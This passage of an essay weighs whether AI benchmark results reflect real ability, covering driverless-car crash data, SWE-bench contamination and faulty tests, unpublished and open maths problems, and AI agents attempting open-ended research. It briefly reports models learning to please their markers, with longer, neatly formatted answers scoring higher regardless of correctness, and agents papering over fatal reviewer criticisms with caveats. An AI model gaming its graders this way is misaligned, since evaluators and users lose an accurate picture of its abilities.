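Driving is a better test in one respect, because performance can be measured by counting crashes, without a panel. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million miles of driving up to June 2026. It found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). By Rapaport's standard, the total number of serious accidents, the cars drive much better than people.

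Yet in November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a section closed for construction. One tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Almost any human driver would have understood at once why the patrol cars were there, just as anyone would understand that a broken leg will probably keep someone from going to the cinema.

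The two facts are compatible because most injuries come from ordinary lapses. Suppose that of every 100 injury crashes by human drivers, 95 involve speed, alcohol or inattention and 5 involve strange situations. A machine that cut the 95 to 8 but doubled the 5 to 10 would have 18 crashes, 82 per cent fewer. It would be safer than people overall but worse at judging strange situations. We can't tell from the average alone whether Waymo's cars are like this, but the construction zone suggests they might be.

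### Have the models seen the answers before?

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that high scores mean much, because a model's training data may have included the questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination. A student who has memorised last year's exam will do well if the examiner reuses it, but the mark is weak evidence of what the student can do.

Their main example is SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real faults in published software. A model has to repair each fault, and automatic tests check whether the repair works. By early 2026, leading models scored close to 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked. In February OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected working repairs.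 It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

The audit gives reason to distrust the scores, which may be too high where models have memorised solutions or too low where tests reject good repairs. The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to problems the model had trouble with, which one would expect to include many of the faulty ones.

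Leading models scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, which another team built partly from private software, compared with over 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith call the contrast striking but note that the new problems were also longer and harder. They cite a review of 55 studies that found no reliable way to detect every kind of contamination. So they are right that a high score on a public test is weak evidence of ability. The best remedy is to use tasks whose answers did not exist, or were not public, when developers trained the model.

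Forecasting contests meet this condition, and in them the bots caught up with the professionals after the audit's target had already become doubtful. Mathematics offers a second check. First Proof, a non-profit foundation, collects research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. According to its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), each AI system gets one attempt at each problem with no human help, and about thirty experts mark the answers without knowing which system wrote them.

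*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems. In October, ProofCouncil, a system that combines several models, solved nine of ten new problems, according to First Proof (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself, at a total cost of $36. The experts were less impressed with the writing. They marked a third of ProofCouncil's answers below zero for clarity, and judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers adequately credited earlier work.

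Open problems are an even stricter test, because nobody had a solution that could leak into the training data. A model may still combine methods it has read about. In a 2026 lecture, Tao described contamination as a matter of degree, ranging from copying a published solution to combining known results in a new way. But mathematicians also build on what they have read, and we do not usually call their work contaminated.

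Tao's better objection to the famous successes was that companies announce them without mentioning the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this in *FrontierMath Erdős* by choosing 68 open problems in advance, all posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and reporting every attempt. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 per cent), and four other models solved none. OpenAI's internal model did better on a different list, with results on 372 of about 4,000 problems (9 per cent).

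These rates are low, but both lists consist of problems that people had failed to solve. A mathematician who settled two of them for $300 each would be doing extraordinarily well. The rates do show that the machines cannot solve hard problems on demand. Contamination can explain some high scores on old public tests, but not the forecasts, the unpublished problems or the new theorems.

### When nobody can check the answer

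The new theorems also resemble the games and the repaired software in that a person or program can tell fairly reliably whether the machine succeeded. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks of this kind and on open-ended ones.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished scientific papers. The agents, which are models that can run programs and use the internet by themselves, had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and more money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then marked the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

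The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the researchers' colleagues who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But both papers were clear rejections, with marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents showed poor judgement. They began with sensible ideas, much like those of the original authors, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One of the authors, Viet Nguyen, complained that the agent had made "a huge leap" by concluding that no useful signal existed after a few had failed. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

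Each agent could send drafts to AI reviewers, and the agents' own reviewer accepted none of them. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed the fatal ones among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. A good researcher would have known which criticisms mattered, and this is much of what people mean by judgement.

Two papers are a small sample, and the markers knew a machine had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but newer models led the field by the end of 2026. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test newer models. Their result describes well what agents did badly in mid-2026, but the history of ARC-AGI-3 suggests it may not last.

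Success on tasks that a computer can check is weaker evidence of ability on other tasks, because reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt. A proof checker can grade millions of attempts a day at almost no cost, whereas experts took days to mark two papers. We should therefore expect training to improve AI fastest on tasks that a computer can grade.

A checker also helps after training. Suppose a model's attempts at some proof succeed only once in a hundred tries. If it makes 500 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

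1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99 per cent,

and the checker will pick it out. Without a checker, the model has 500 attempts, of which about five are good, and somebody has to recognise them. If the model can't do so itself, its performance falls back towards 1 per cent. The same model could thus look brilliant at mathematics and hopeless at choosing a business strategy, even if its first ideas were equally good in both.

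When people or other models mark its answers, a machine can also learn to give the kind of answer the marker favours. Landgrebe and Smith cite research showing that models used as judges give higher marks to longer answers and to those with citations and neat formatting, whether or not the content is correct. They also describe a public ranking based on which of two answers users prefer, where some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. A high place in such a ranking may reflect how much people like a model's answers rather than how wise the answers are.

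Yudkowsky responded to the Riemann proof by writing that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Much work that looks open-ended has parts that can be tested. Engineers can see whether a design stands up, and doctors can see whether patients recover, though the results may take years and luck plays a part. Skills learnt on testable work may also carry over to work that is harder to test. The forecasting bots caught up with the professionals even though nobody could check their answers when they made them and they had no chance to try again.

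But the forecasters' questions got definite answers within months, so the makers of the bots could see which methods worked. *Open-world evaluations*, which give an agent a long, messy task in the real world and study everything it does, are one attempt to go beyond such questions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes the first experiment by a group that includes Kirgis and Kapoor, in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. The agent needed help once, when it forgot where some login details were stored. But even in this experiment, Apple's approval gave a clear sign of success.

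People don't supply a clear standard for the hardest judgements either. NeurIPS, the conference whose marking scheme the two AI papers failed, has twice had separate committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. A machine that agreed with one committee as often as the other committee did would match people in one sense, but we would not know whether the machine or either committee had chosen the best papers. To find out, someone would have to follow the papers for years to see which ones other researchers built on.
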